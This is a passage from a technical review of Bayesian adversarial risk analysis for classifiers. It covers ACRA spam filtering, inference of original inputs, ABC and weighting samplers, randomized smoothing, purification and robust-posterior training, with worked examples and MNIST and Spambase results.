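| Uncertainty k | q if the word costs 0.4–0.6 | q if the word is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The best filter changes at q = 1/3 and again at q = 8/9. A confident defender who assumes the usual cost should therefore flag mail without the words, while an equally confident one who thinks the words cost nothing should do the opposite. If k is 0.1 or more, both should pass all mail. The assumed cost can therefore reverse which mail the filter flags.

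More uncertainty pushes q towards one half here because the spammer has only two versions to compare. In the real experiment he can choose among dozens of words, and the procedure draws a separate estimate for each. The more these estimates vary, the more likely it is that at least one word looks good enough to add. The unaltered message is therefore his best choice less often, and the forecast spreads over many words.

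*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego, 2020) presents a later version of the method that drops the cost and gives the spammer utility 1 if his message gets through and 0 if it doesn't. He then sends the version with the lowest drawn estimate of the probability of being classified as spam. This removes the gamma distributions from the model. It also removes the risk coefficient, since the spammer's appetite for risk can't affect his choice when there are only two outcomes and no costs. But nothing in this model discourages him from rewriting the whole message, so the defender has to limit the changes by hand. The paper set the limit at two words, inserted or removed. In ten repetitions on the Spambase emails, the method raised the accuracy of naive Bayes on attacked mail from 77.4% to 92.4%.

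### Beliefs about beliefs

To estimate properly how the filter will treat a message, the spammer would need to know the defender's word frequencies, her utilities and her forecast of his attacks. When the defender guesses his estimate, she therefore faces the same regress of beliefs about beliefs as the agency that forecasts hijackings.

Naveiro and colleagues recommend the stopping rule of Rios and Rios Insua, which uses a non-informative distribution at the level where no more information is available. Their experiments stop at the first level and use the beta distribution around r in place of further reasoning. Rios Insua and colleagues apply the same stopping rule to attackers who act without seeing the model. An attacker who can see the model does not need to guess the defender's reasoning, because he can run the filter on each version of his message.

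The forecast can depend on where the defender stops reasoning. Suppose everyone in the one-word example is certain of their beliefs and adding the word takes little effort. A spammer who expects an ordinary filter adds the word, so q = 1. If he expects a defender who has foreseen this and flags mail with the word, he leaves his message alone, and q = 0. If he expects her to have foreseen that too, q is 1 again. Each further round of reasoning reverses the forecast, so adding rounds doesn't make it converge.

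A non-informative distribution at the last level stops the reversals, but the defender has to be clear about whose ignorance it describes. If she doesn't know the spammer's estimates of the two chances, she can draw each estimate uniformly between 0 and 1. With the experiment's costs, q is then about 0.39, and she passes all mail. If she thinks the spammer doesn't know the chances himself, she assumes he puts both at 50%. He then has no reason to add the word, so q is 0 and she flags mail without it.

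### The spam experiment

The ACRA experiment used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, from the public Spambase collection. In each of 100 repetitions, Naveiro and colleagues trained naive Bayes on a random 75% of the emails and let a simulated spammer add at most one word to each spam message in the remaining 25%. ACRA took its word frequencies from the same model, so it differed from the naive Bayes baseline only in allowing for attacks.

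The simulated spammer knew the exact value of r for every version of his message. The paper calls this the worst case, but he was trying to lower r, while ACRA's decisions also depend on the attack forecast. A spammer who knew the whole method might have found messages with a higher r that still got through.

The table gives the results for 0/1 utilities and k = 0.1. The last four rows come from a faster version of ACRA that samples only some of the possible originals.

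| Filter | Mail | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | clean | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | attacked | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| ACRA | attacked | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |
| ACRA, sample of 75% | attacked | 91.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| ACRA, sample of 50% | attacked | 90.5% | 2.7% | 19.9% |
| ACRA, sample of 25% | attacked | 88.5% | 2.1% | 26.0% |
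| ACRA, sample of 10% | attacked | 84.1% | 1.6% | 37.0% |

Two further results support reading the misprinted 0.680 as 6.8%. In Naveiro Flores's thesis, the plot of this error rate ends at 0.08, and a test on the same emails with two added words gives 6.6%.

About nine tenths of ACRA's 3.3-point lead over naive Bayes on unaltered mail comes from legitimate messages. Like the 2004 filter, ACRA predicts that spammers will alter nearly everything they send, so it lets through suspicious-looking legitimate messages that naive Bayes would block.

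This could go wrong if many spammers send their messages unaltered, because ACRA would also be more likely to accept those as legitimate. Naveiro and colleagues say that ACRA beats naive Bayes on unaltered data as well as attacked data, but all of their ACRA results are for attacked mail. A filter has to handle both, so the lack of a test on unaltered mail is an important gap.

They also repeated the experiment with three other sets of utilities, in which the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 2, 5 or 10. A higher penalty made ACRA block less legitimate mail and miss more spam, as it should. In all four settings, ACRA made more errors of both kinds as k grew, though its accuracy stayed above 90%. One would expect this decline when the simulated spammer behaves exactly as the defender's best guess predicts, since any extra uncertainty is then unnecessary.

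### Wrong assumptions about the attacker

Naveiro and colleagues compared ACRA with the game-theoretic filter in two experiments. In the first, they drew each of the spammer's estimates from a beta distribution centred on the defender's value, and varied both the distribution's actual spread and the spread that ACRA assumed. ACRA's accuracy was above 89% for every combination of the two spreads.

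They admitted that this might favour ACRA, because ACRA also assumes a beta distribution. So in the second version they added a uniformly distributed error to the defender's value, and ACRA's accuracy stayed above 87%.

Both tests changed only the spammer's estimates of detection. His gain, cost per word and risk tolerance stayed at the defender's average values, and he never added more words than she had assumed he could. The tests varied the estimates because they are the hardest part to assess, which is reasonable. But the cost per word may matter just as much, as the one-word example suggests, and the defender's distribution for it is so narrow that a moderate error would put the true value outside it.

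### Computing time

To classify one message, ACRA runs K simulations for every possible original, and in each simulation the spammer compares every version he could send. For a message with ten of the listed words and eleven possible originals, ACRA evaluates about 500,000 options when K = 1,000. If spammers can add two words instead of one, there are 56 possible originals and about 60 million options to evaluate.

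The faster version in the table draws a sample of N originals x₁, …, x_N, favouring those that are common in spam, and estimates the sum in the ACRA rule as

(Q/N) Σ p(xₙ→x'|xₙ,+)

where Q is the total of p(x|+) over all possible originals. Calculating Q still means going through all of them, but this takes far less work than simulating attacks on each. The filter flags the message as soon as the estimate is two standard deviations above the threshold. This margin probably explains why small samples miss so much spam while blocking so little legitimate mail, since a noisy estimate rarely clears it. For a message with eleven possible originals, a 10% sample is only about one of them.

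Sampling half of the originals made the filter twice as fast for the median message and 5.3 times as fast on average, because it could stop very early on some messages. In a separate test without early stopping, spreading the work over 16 processor cores made it about 4.9 times as fast. Naveiro and colleagues conclude that these savings make ACRA practical for operational use. However, they report speedups but no running times, so their figures don't show whether a mail server could keep up with incoming messages.

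The tests with two added words used the half-sample version. On Spambase, ACRA missed 19% of the spam, compared with 60% for naive Bayes. ACRA's overall accuracy was 96% on Ling-Spam and 82% on Enron-Spam. On Enron-Spam, it still blocked 13% of the legitimate mail, less than half as much as naive Bayes but far more than most people would accept from a mail filter.

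## How can the original input be inferred for larger and more varied classifiers?

ACRA requires a model of how features vary within each class, handles only two classes, and considers every possible original of the received message. A defender whose neural network sorts images into ten classes has no such model and could never list every possible original. The averaged rule in the 2020 preprint by Gallego and colleagues is meant for such classifiers.

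### Averaging the ordinary prediction

If x' arrives, the probability of class y is

p(y|x') = ∫ p(y|x) p(x|x') dx

Here p(y|x) is the trained classifier's usual output for an unaltered input x, and p(x|x') is the defender's distribution over the original input x given the observed input x'. If the features are discrete, the integral becomes a sum. The method is the same for any number of classes.

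The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. Support vector machines (SVMs) assign classes without estimating probabilities, so Rios Insua and colleagues suggest first converting an SVM's outputs to probabilities with a calibration technique such as Platt scaling.

By Bayes' rule, p(x|x') is proportional to p(x'|x) p(x), where p(x'|x) models the attacker's behavior. An original x is a strong candidate if it is common to begin with and the attacker would probably have turned it into x'.

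The formula assumes that someone who knew the original would learn nothing more about the class from the alteration. This assumption fails when only spammers edit their messages, as in the one-word filter example. It introduces little error for images, because anyone who could see the original picture of a 7 would already know it was a 7.

### Running the attack forwards

The defender rarely has a formula for p(x|x'), but she can draw samples from it by simulating attacks:

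1. Draw an original x from p(x), for instance by picking a training example at random.
2. Draw a label y from p(y|x).
3. If the attacker alters inputs of class y, draw his gains, costs and beliefs and find his best alteration. Otherwise leave x as it is.
4. Keep x if the result equals x', and discard it if not.

This is rejection sampling. The probability that a round draws a particular original x and passes the test is p(x) p(x'|x). Among the rounds that pass, x therefore appears with probability p(x) p(x'|x) / p(x'), which is p(x|x') by Bayes' rule. The defender then averages p(y|x) over the originals she kept.

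Suppose the one-word filter from earlier, with q = 0.2, receives a message that contains "meeting". Out of 1,000 simulated messages, 400 have the word from the start and 600 don't. Of those 600, 360 are spam, and the simulated spammers add the word to 72 of them. The defender keeps the 472 messages that now contain the word, so she puts the probability that the original lacked it at 72/472, or 15%. The ordinary classifier gives a 60% chance of spam without the word and 10% with it, and the weighted average is 17.6%. Counting the spam labels among the kept messages gives the correct probability, 112/472, or 23.7%.

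The sampler keeps only a fraction p(x') of its draws. In the example that is almost half, but most real inputs are individually very rare. To estimate a probability to within about five percentage points, the defender needs around 100 kept originals. If x' has a probability of one in a million, she has to simulate 100 million attacks to classify one input. With continuous features, such as measurements or finely graded pixels, a simulated input practically never matches x' exactly, so the sampler keeps nothing.

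### Accepting near misses

Gallego and colleagues therefore relax the test in the last step. The sampler keeps x if the simulated result x̃ lies within a tolerance δ of the input that arrived:

distance( s(x̃), s(x') ) ≤ δ

The function s can return the whole input or a few summary statistics, such as a message's length and its number of suspicious words. Statisticians call this method approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). It requires only the ability to simulate attacks, so the defender doesn't have to specify the probability of any particular alteration.

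Both shortcuts change what the sampler estimates. The sampler is exact when δ = 0 and it compares the whole input. If δ is so large that every draw passes, the kept originals are a random sample of the data, and the prediction is the overall share of each class, regardless of the input received. Summary statistics also lose information, because two messages with the same length and number of suspicious words count as identical even if the words differ. This loss is harmless only if the statistics keep everything in x' that helps to identify the original.

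When inputs have many features, the tolerance may have to be large for the defender to accept a useful share of draws. Suppose an input has 76 binary features that behave like independent fair coins. An exact match then takes 2⁷⁶ draws on average, or about 76 sextillion. Allowing up to three features to differ raises the acceptance rate by a factor of 73,000, but a match still takes about 10¹⁸ draws. To accept one draw in 46,000, the defender would have to allow 20 features to differ. Real features are correlated, and many are nearly always absent, so actual acceptance rates are higher than this. The same problem arises with continuous features. With d of them and a small tolerance δ, halving δ divides the acceptance rate by about 2ᵈ, which is roughly 1,000 for ten features and 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

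The wide tolerance also weakens the attacker model's influence on the result. If the attacker changes one feature and the sampler ignores differences of up to 20, the simulated attack hardly affects which originals the sampler accepts. The attacker model can affect the result only if the tolerance is small compared with the attack.

Searching only near x' reduces the number of possible originals, but the defender still needs p(x) to weight them. If an attacker can change at most one of 76 binary features, there are 77 possible originals, and the defender could simulate attacks on each. Most of these inputs probably never occur in her training data, however, and a discriminative classifier doesn't provide p(x). She can either avoid estimating p(x) by drawing training examples, which rarely match, or list the nearby originals and build a model of the inputs.

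*Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) presented an earlier method that lists the possible originals. It assumes the attacker disguises a program only by switching binary features on, so the possible originals of a received program are all the versions with some of its active features switched off. A program with 30 active features has 2³⁰ of these, about a billion, so the method samples originals at random up to a set maximum. It limits the number of simulated attacks in the same way.

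If the sampling treats all billion versions alike, a typical draw has about 15 features switched off, although a disguise that adds 15 features may be much less likely than one that adds one or two. Only 466 of the billion versions differ from the received program in two features or fewer, and a uniform sample of a few thousand would almost certainly miss them all. Sampling more often from originals that are easy to disguise would fix this.

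### Why the weights matter

The classification can depend on how the possible originals are weighted. Suppose a malware detector with 76 binary features gives a program a 20% chance of being malicious. An attacker may have changed one feature, so there are 77 possible originals, including the program itself. Assume all 77 are equally common in clean data. The detector gives 20% for the program itself and for 73 of the others, because the features in which they differ barely affect its output. It gives 90% for the remaining three.

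If the defender gives all 77 equal weight, the average is 23%, barely more than the unprotected answer.

But an attacker who wants to disguise malware has a reason to change a feature that does matter, so the three suspicious originals are his most likely starting points. If the defender's forecast puts 60% of the weight on them, the average rises to 62%.

This helps only if the forecast is right. If nobody altered the program, the same weights triple her suspicion of it without justification. A single changed feature is also the easiest case for inference, with only 77 possible originals. Allowing up to four changes raises that number to about 1.4 million.

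### When the attack depends on the model's parameters

The 2020 formula folds the classifier's parameters θ into p(y|x). But an attacker who knows the model will choose different alterations for different parameters, so what the defender believes about the original depends on what she believes about θ. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, by Pablo Arce, Roi Naveiro and David Ríos Insua, infers the two together:

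p(y|x',T) = ∫∫ p(y|x,θ) p(x,θ|x',T) dx dθ

where T is the training data. To approximate this, the defender takes S samples θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior and uses N training inputs x₁, …, x_N as the candidate originals. For each parameter sample, she weights the candidates by how probably an attack would have turned them into x':

wₛᵢ = p(x'|xᵢ,θₛ) / Σₖ p(x'|xₖ,θₛ)

The prediction from that parameter sample is then Pₛ(y) = Σᵢ wₛᵢ p(y|xᵢ,θₛ).

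It remains to combine the S predictions. The offline version gives them equal weight:

p(y|x',T) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ Pₛ(y)

This assumes that x' carries negligible information about the parameters, so the posterior stays as it was after training. The online version drops the assumption. By Bayes' rule, p(θ|x',T) is proportional to p(x'|θ) p(θ|T), so a parameter sample deserves more weight if it makes the arrival of x' more probable. Writing Lₛ = Σᵢ p(x'|xᵢ,θₛ) for how well sample s explains x', the prediction becomes

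p(y|x',T) ≈ Σₛ Lₛ Pₛ(y) / Σₛ Lₛ

Suppose one parameter sample gives a 90% chance of spam and another gives 30%, but the received message is four times as likely under the second. The offline version weights the two equally and gives 60%. The online version weights them 0.2 and 0.8 and gives 42%.

If the attack doesn't depend on θ, every Lₛ is the same and the two versions agree. They differ only when the attacker uses the parameters, and then it matters how he knows them. Reweighting treats his choice as evidence about the true θ, which makes sense if he understands the problem better than the defender does. A fraudster, for example, may know more than his bank about how fraud differs from normal spending. But an attacker who has only obtained a copy of the deployed model knows only what the defender learned from the training data. His alteration is then no new evidence about θ, and equal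 weights are correct. Even so, in tests on handwritten digits the online version gave much better probabilities than the offline one, with similar accuracy.

### What the weights cost

Weighting candidates avoids the wasted draws of rejection sampling, but it requires the defender to evaluate p(x'|x,θ), which has no known formula for many attacks. An optimiser such as PGD produces an attacked input but no density. One solution is to add Gaussian noise to its output. The probability of x' given a candidate then depends on the distance between x' and the attacked version of that candidate, so the defender must simulate an attack for every combination of candidate and parameter sample.

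Five parameter samples and 100 training inputs give 500 combinations. On one A100 graphics processor, the online version took 2.47 seconds to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary Bayesian network. On three small regression datasets, it took about 3.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. The training inputs also have to stay in memory while the model is in use.

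A sample of a hundred digits contains about ten examples of each, and none may look much like the received image, x'. High dimension makes this worse. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the assumed Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, and the two best candidates lie at squared distances of 30 and 31 from x'. The closer one gets e⁵⁰ times the weight of the other, so nearly all the probability falls on a single training image. Wider noise spreads the weight over more images, but they include other digits. Choosing the tolerance in ABC involves the same trade-off.

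Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 96% to 89% for the online version and 87% for the offline one, which Arce and colleagues attribute to this kind of oversmoothing. The method never uses the classifier's prediction for x' itself, so even an unaltered image gets a prediction based on other handwritten digits.

### Randomized smoothing as a special case

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an input and needs neither stored training data nor simulated attacks. Arce and colleagues show that it follows from their formula if a point estimate θ̂ replaces the posterior over parameters, the prior over inputs is flat, and the attack adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every feature.

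With a point estimate, the average over θ disappears:

p(y|x') = ∫ p(y|x,θ̂) p(x|x') dx

Because p(x) is constant, Bayes' rule makes p(x|x') proportional to the noise density alone:

p(x|x') ∝ p(x'|x) ∝ exp( −‖x' − x‖² / 2σ² )

Swapping x and x' leaves this expression unchanged. Read as a function of x, it is therefore a Gaussian density centred on x' with variance σ² in each direction, and the original has the same distribution as x' + δ, where δ is fresh noise of the same kind. Substituting this gives

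p(y|x') = E[ p(y|x' + δ, θ̂) ]

which is the average prediction over noisy copies of the received input. ∎

This averages probabilities, while the usual method counts votes. The two agree if the classifier always outputs probabilities of 0 or 1, but they can differ otherwise. If 60% of the noisy copies give class A a probability of 0.51 and the rest give it 0.01, A wins the vote although its average probability is 0.31.

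The flat prior is the least believable of the assumptions, since it treats random static and a digit as equally plausible originals. Suppose a feature's unaltered values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the attack adds noise with variance 0.25, and the classifier receives the value 2. Bayes' rule then gives the original value a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2. The mean is below 2 because values near 2 are rare in clean data. Under a flat prior, the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.25, so smoothing never moves an input back towards typical clean data.

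It has an advantage that the Bayesian derivation doesn't explain, however. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the leading class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, then no alteration shorter than

(σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, that length is 0.64. The guarantee covers every alteration within this distance, including one by an attacker who knows the classifier perfectly, even though the derivation above assumed an attacker who adds noise at random. In practice it holds with high probability rather than certainty, because the defender estimates the shares from a finite number of copies.

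In the example with 77 possible originals, giving them all equal weight is roughly equivalent to smoothing for binary features, with a flat prior and an attacker who changes features at random. This barely changed the detector's output. When the attacker has clear preferences, a correct model of them can help more than noise, though it offers no guarantee.

### Restoring a single input

Adversarial purification also tries to undo the attack, but it produces one restored input x̂ and classifies that. In the notation above, it replaces p(x|x') with a distribution that puts all its weight on x̂, so the prediction is p(y|x̂,θ̂).

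Some purifiers work without the classifier, using a generative model trained on clean data to move the received input towards something that looks normal. The best-known example, by Nie and co-workers, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images step by step. Other purifiers use the classifier to guide the restoration. The method of Lin and co-workers follows the classifier's gradients towards inputs that it labels confidently.

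Purification makes a prediction from a single restored input, so the prediction ignores any doubt about the original. Suppose the defender assigns a 70% probability to an original that the classifier considers 99% likely to be spam, and 30% to one that it considers 5% likely. Purification restores the more probable original and reports a 99% probability of spam, whereas averaging over both gives 71%. If the filter blocks messages above 85%, it discards this message with purification and delivers it with averaging. Ignoring the doubt is a particular problem when some of the defender's errors are worse than others. An attacker who knows the purifier can also try to craft inputs that it restores incorrectly.

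A diffusion purifier has a usable model of what clean images look like, which the 2025 approximation cannot get from a hundred stored digits. The process is also random, so repeated runs give different restorations. Averaging the predictions over many runs would recover some of the missing uncertainty, although the variation between runs comes from the purifier's own noise rather than a forecast of the attacker's behavior.

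Arce and colleagues suggest neural posterior estimation as another possible way to infer the original input, but leave it for later work. The defender would simulate attacks on many clean inputs in advance and train a network to turn any received x' into a distribution over originals. Most of the computation would then be done before the classifier is in use. But the defender also knows the labels of the inputs she altered, so she could train a classifier on them directly, without inferring the originals. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024) call the ABC sampler an "initial procedure" in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, the journal version of the 2020 preprint, and also move the defence into training for large problems.

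## How can uncertainty about the attacker be built into training?

Sampling from p(x|x') discards most of the simulated attacks and has to start again for every received input. Sampling from p(x'|x) takes much less computation, because the defender simulates one attack on an input whose original form she knows, and every run gives her a usable sample.

The defender knows the original inputs, before any attack, only in her training data. For large problems, Gallego and colleagues therefore move the defence into training. This requires a differentiable classifier, because the defender needs gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the inputs and parameters. The trained model then classifies new inputs as usual. Decision trees don't have these gradients, so a defender who uses a random forest would still have to infer the original inputs.

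### Sampling attacks with noisy gradient steps

FGSM produces a single altered input for each original, so adversarial training with FGSM treats the attacker's move as certain. The 2020 method draws the move at random. Starting from a training input, it takes steps of the form

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε · sign(∇ₓ log p(y|xₜ, β)) + ξₜ, with ξₜ ~ N(0, 2ε)

where β stands for the network's weights. The gradient lowers the probability of the true label y, as in FGSM, and the noise ξₜ makes each run end somewhere else. Each simulation also draws a step size ε from a gamma or rescaled beta distribution and a number of steps from a Poisson distribution. These draws express the defender's doubt about how strong and how persistent the attacker is.

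The steps imitate Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution by following its gradient and adding noise. The intended distribution is proportional to 1/p(y|x,β), which favours inputs that the classifier gets wrong. But because the formula includes the sign function, the steps don't sample from that distribution. The noise is also large. At ε = 0.01, a step moves each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. The harmful moves add up across hundreds of pixels while the noise mostly cancels, but the picture is much noisier than one from FGSM.

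The attacker may also be uncertain about the network's weights. To represent this, the defender trains several copies of the network with noisy gradient steps, so that their weights approximate draws from the posterior. But in the printed algorithm, each copy trains on attacks computed from its own gradients, which simulates an attacker who knows its exact weights. To simulate an attacker who doesn't, the defender would have to compute attacks on one copy and train another copy on them.

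### The four-term objective

For each original x and altered version x', training maximises

log p(y|x,β) + log p(y|x',β) − |f(x) − f(x')| − |log p(x|β) − log p(x'|β)|

Here f(x) is the list of scores, or logits, that the network converts into class probabilities. The objective rewards the correct label for both versions of the input. It also penalises any difference between their logits, an existing technique called adversarial logit pairing. It penalises any difference between their densities p(x|β) and p(x'|β) as well. Gallego and colleagues derive the density from the classifier by setting p(x|β) proportional to the sum of exp f(x)[y] over the classes y. The unknown constant of proportionality cancels in the difference.

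The density penalty cannot exceed the logit penalty, because the logarithm of that sum changes by at most the largest change in any single logit. The density penalty therefore mainly adds weight to changes that raise or lower all the logits equally, which do not affect the class probabilities.

Gallego and colleagues include it to justify a shortcut. Their decision rule averages predictions over p(x|x'), which by Bayes' rule is

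p(x|x') = p(x'|x) p(x) / p(x')

If p(x) ≈ p(x'), they argue, the two densities cancel and p(x|x') ≈ p(x'|x), so the distribution that is easy to sample can replace the hard one.

The penalty uses the wrong density in its denominator. The numerator, p(x), is the density of x among unaltered inputs, so the denominator should be the density of x' among inputs as they arrive, attacks included, which is ∫ p(x'|x) p(x) dx. The penalty uses the unaltered density at x' instead. Suppose half of all messages contain a certain word before any attack, and attackers add it to every message that lacks it. Let x be a message without the word and x' a message with it. Both unaltered densities are 0.5 and p(x'|x) = 1, so using the unaltered density in the denominator would give p(x|x') = 1. The correct denominator is 1, because every message now arrives with the word, and this gives p(x|x') = 0.5, since only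 half of those messages originally lacked it.

The classifier doesn't actually need the shortcut. If the logit penalty works, p(y|x,β) ≈ p(y|x',β) for every original that could have become x', and then

∫ p(y|x,β) p(x|x') dx ≈ p(y|x',β) ∫ p(x|x') dx = p(y|x',β)

whatever the weights p(x|x') are. The ordinary prediction for the received input is then already the protected one. This works only as long as the logits also agree under attacks that differ from the simulated ones.

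Gallego and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits with a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units, using 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Under both FGSM and PGD attacks, the network trained with their method was more robust than an undefended network and one given ordinary adversarial training. They attribute the improvement to the modelled uncertainty, but their method also adds the logit and density penalties, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

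They also measured the energy gap, defined as the average of log p(x'|β) over attacked test digits minus the average of log p(x|β) over clean ones. Under PGD, it was 2.204 for the undefended network, 1.763 with adversarial training and 0.070 with ARA training. The undefended network therefore assigned attacked digits about nine times the probability of clean ones (e^2.204 ≈ 9). This implausible result is possible because nothing in the objective fits p(x|β) to the data, so it is not a real model of handwriting. The small gap with ARA training shows that the network's scores are stable on average, which the training directly rewards, but increases for some digits can offset decreases for others.

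### The robust posterior

Arce and colleagues start from a likelihood instead of a list of penalties. Suppose that a classifier with parameters θ will receive an altered version x' in place of the training input xᵢ. Its probability for the correct label yᵢ, averaged over the attacks that the defender considers possible, is

p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ) = E[ p(yᵢ|x',θ) ], with x' drawn from the attack channel p(x'|xᵢ,θ)

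Multiplying these over the training examples and applying Bayes' rule gives the robust posterior:

p(θ|T) ∝ p(θ) ∏ᵢ E[ p(yᵢ|x',θ) ]

The robust posterior gives little weight to parameters that fit the clean data but fail under likely attacks. It equals the ordinary posterior if the attacker never changes anything, and Arce and colleagues also obtain adversarial training as a limiting case. To make a prediction, the defender averages p(y|x',θ) over the robust posterior, which takes no longer than an ordinary Bayesian prediction.

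A neural network's robust posterior has no usable formula, so they approximate it by variational inference. They take a simple family of distributions q(θ), with an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjust the means and variances to maximise

E_q[ Σᵢ log E[ p(yᵢ|x',θ) ] ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising this expression gives the q in the simple family that is closest to the robust posterior by the same measure.

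The logarithm of an average causes trouble here. With only a few simulated attacks per example, the estimated average is noisy, and taking its logarithm biases the gradient. Jensen's inequality says that log E[p] is at least E[log p], so Arce and colleagues move the logarithm inside and maximise a lower bound:

E_q[ Σᵢ E[ log p(yᵢ|x',θ) ] ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

A single simulated attack per example now gives an unbiased estimate.

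### Moving the logarithm

If q could take any shape, the best choice for the new objective would be

q*(θ) ∝ p(θ) ∏ᵢ exp( E[ log p(yᵢ|x',θ) ] )

This replaces the average probability of the correct label with its geometric mean. Suppose two attacks are equally likely. One network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 under the first attack and 0.001 under the second, while another gives it 0.4 under both. The averages are 0.45 for the first network and 0.4 for the second, so the robust posterior slightly favours the first network. The geometric means are 0.03 and 0.4, so the new objective favours the second network by a factor of 13.

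Moving the logarithm inside the average over attacks can improve predictions, although Arce and colleagues treat it as an approximation. The new objective is the ordinary log-likelihood of simulated pairs (x', y). If the attack doesn't depend on θ, then with enough data and a flexible enough model, maximising it gives the true probability p(y|x') for the assumed attacker. The robust posterior need not do so. In the one-word filter with q = 0.2, a message that arrives with the word is spam with probability 23.7%. Fitting the filter with the logarithm inside gives this value, while maximising the robust likelihood gives 14.5%. The robust likelihood depends only on the average prediction over the attacks on each original, so a prediction that is too low for one version can be offset by one that is too high for another.

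Arce and colleagues compared the new objective on digits with a bound that approaches the original as K, the number of simulated attacks per example, grows. With K = 50, accuracy under PGD was 83% for the new objective and 74% for the tighter bound. With K = 1 the two formulas are identical, yet their accuracies were 67% and 71%, with standard deviations of about 25 points. These results are too noisy to establish that the new objective is better, but they don't suggest that moving the logarithm does harm.

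### Choosing the attack channel

The defender still has to specify p(x'|x,θ). Arce and colleagues tried three kinds of channel:

- A one-step attack plus noise: x' = x + ε g/‖g‖ + η, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and η is Gaussian noise. The attack moves the input a total distance of ε in the most harmful direction.
- A mixture. With probability 0.4 the input receives only noise. Otherwise it receives a noisy one-step attack at distance 1, which aims with equal probability to raise the usual classification loss, to raise the loss that Carlini and Wagner designed for attacks, or to make the prediction more uncertain.
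- A learned attacker. A second network takes the input and its label and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over altered inputs. The two networks train in turns, the attacker to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to label the attacker's samples correctly.

Unlike ACRA's forecasts, these channels don't include the attacker's gains or costs. Their attacker mostly wants to increase the defender's loss, as in adversarial training, and the defender sets the mixture's probabilities by hand. A channel derived from a random utility would fit the framework, but the experiments don't include one.

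Past attacks could also supply information about the attacker. *SHERLOC* (2026) presents a method that infers an attacker's characteristics from those attacks and uses them to build a training penalty specific to that attacker. The paper demonstrates the method on linear and polynomial models.

### Why the two kinds of protection differ

Even with the same channel, protection during training and protection at the time of use generally give different predictions. Arce and colleagues prove this with a model that is simple enough to solve mostly by hand. The unaltered feature x is normal with mean 0, the attacker changes it to x' = (1+ε)x + ν, where ν is Gaussian noise, and the outcome is y = θx plus noise with variance σ². Let μ and v be the mean and variance of θ after ordinary training. With protection at the time of use, the variance of the prediction is

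σ² + λ²x'²v + τ²(μ² + v)

where λx' is the expected original and τ² is the variance of the original given x'. With protection during training, it is

σ² + x'²w

where w is the variance of θ under the robust posterior. If the defender receives x' = 0, the second expression equals σ², while the first equals σ² + τ²(μ² + v). They can agree only if τ² = 0, which requires that x' reveals the original exactly. ∎

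In the earlier example, where the unaltered feature has variance 1 and the attack adds noise with variance 0.25, τ² is 0.2. If θ is known to be 2 and σ² is 1, the predictive variance for x' = 0 is 1.8 with protection at the time of use and 1 with protection during training. The variance is lower with protection during training because the trained model treats the received 0 as the original value, while inference at the time of use accounts for the possibility that the original was different.

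Part of this difference comes from the rigid model. With plenty of data, the objective with the logarithm inside would shrink the fitted slope from 2 to 1.6. The defender would then predict 3.2 for x' = 2, as she would with protection at the time of use. If she also estimated the noise variance instead of fixing it at 1, she would get the correct variance of 1.8. A flexible model can therefore learn the right predictions during training, at least when the attack doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

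### Results on digits

The main benchmark used MNIST and a small Bayesian network with two convolutional layers. The strongest attack used to test accuracy was 50-step PGD, which could move each image up to an L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) of 2, twice the distance used in the training mixture. In the table, "half clean" means that half of each training batch was unaltered. The last two columns give the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label. Lower is better.

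| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | NLL, clean | NLL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training, one-step, half clean | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step, attacks only | 0.84 | 0.58 | 2.90 | 5.62 |
| Noisy one-step, half clean | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacker, attacks only | 0.59 | 0.47 | 9.24 | 10.70 |
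| Learned attacker, half clean | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Time of use, online | 0.89 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Time of use, offline | 0.87 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |

The online method was the most accurate under PGD, but it lost accuracy on clean digits, so it beats the mixture overall only if attackers alter more than about 42% of inputs this strongly. The mixture also takes far less computation to use. It roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds, and added nothing to the prediction time.

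Adding noise to one-step training raised accuracy under PGD attack from 14% to 67%. Arce and colleagues take this as evidence for modelling the attack as random. But noise may also help by making the network less sensitive to small changes of any kind. The benchmark doesn't include a network trained with noise alone, so it can't separate these explanations.

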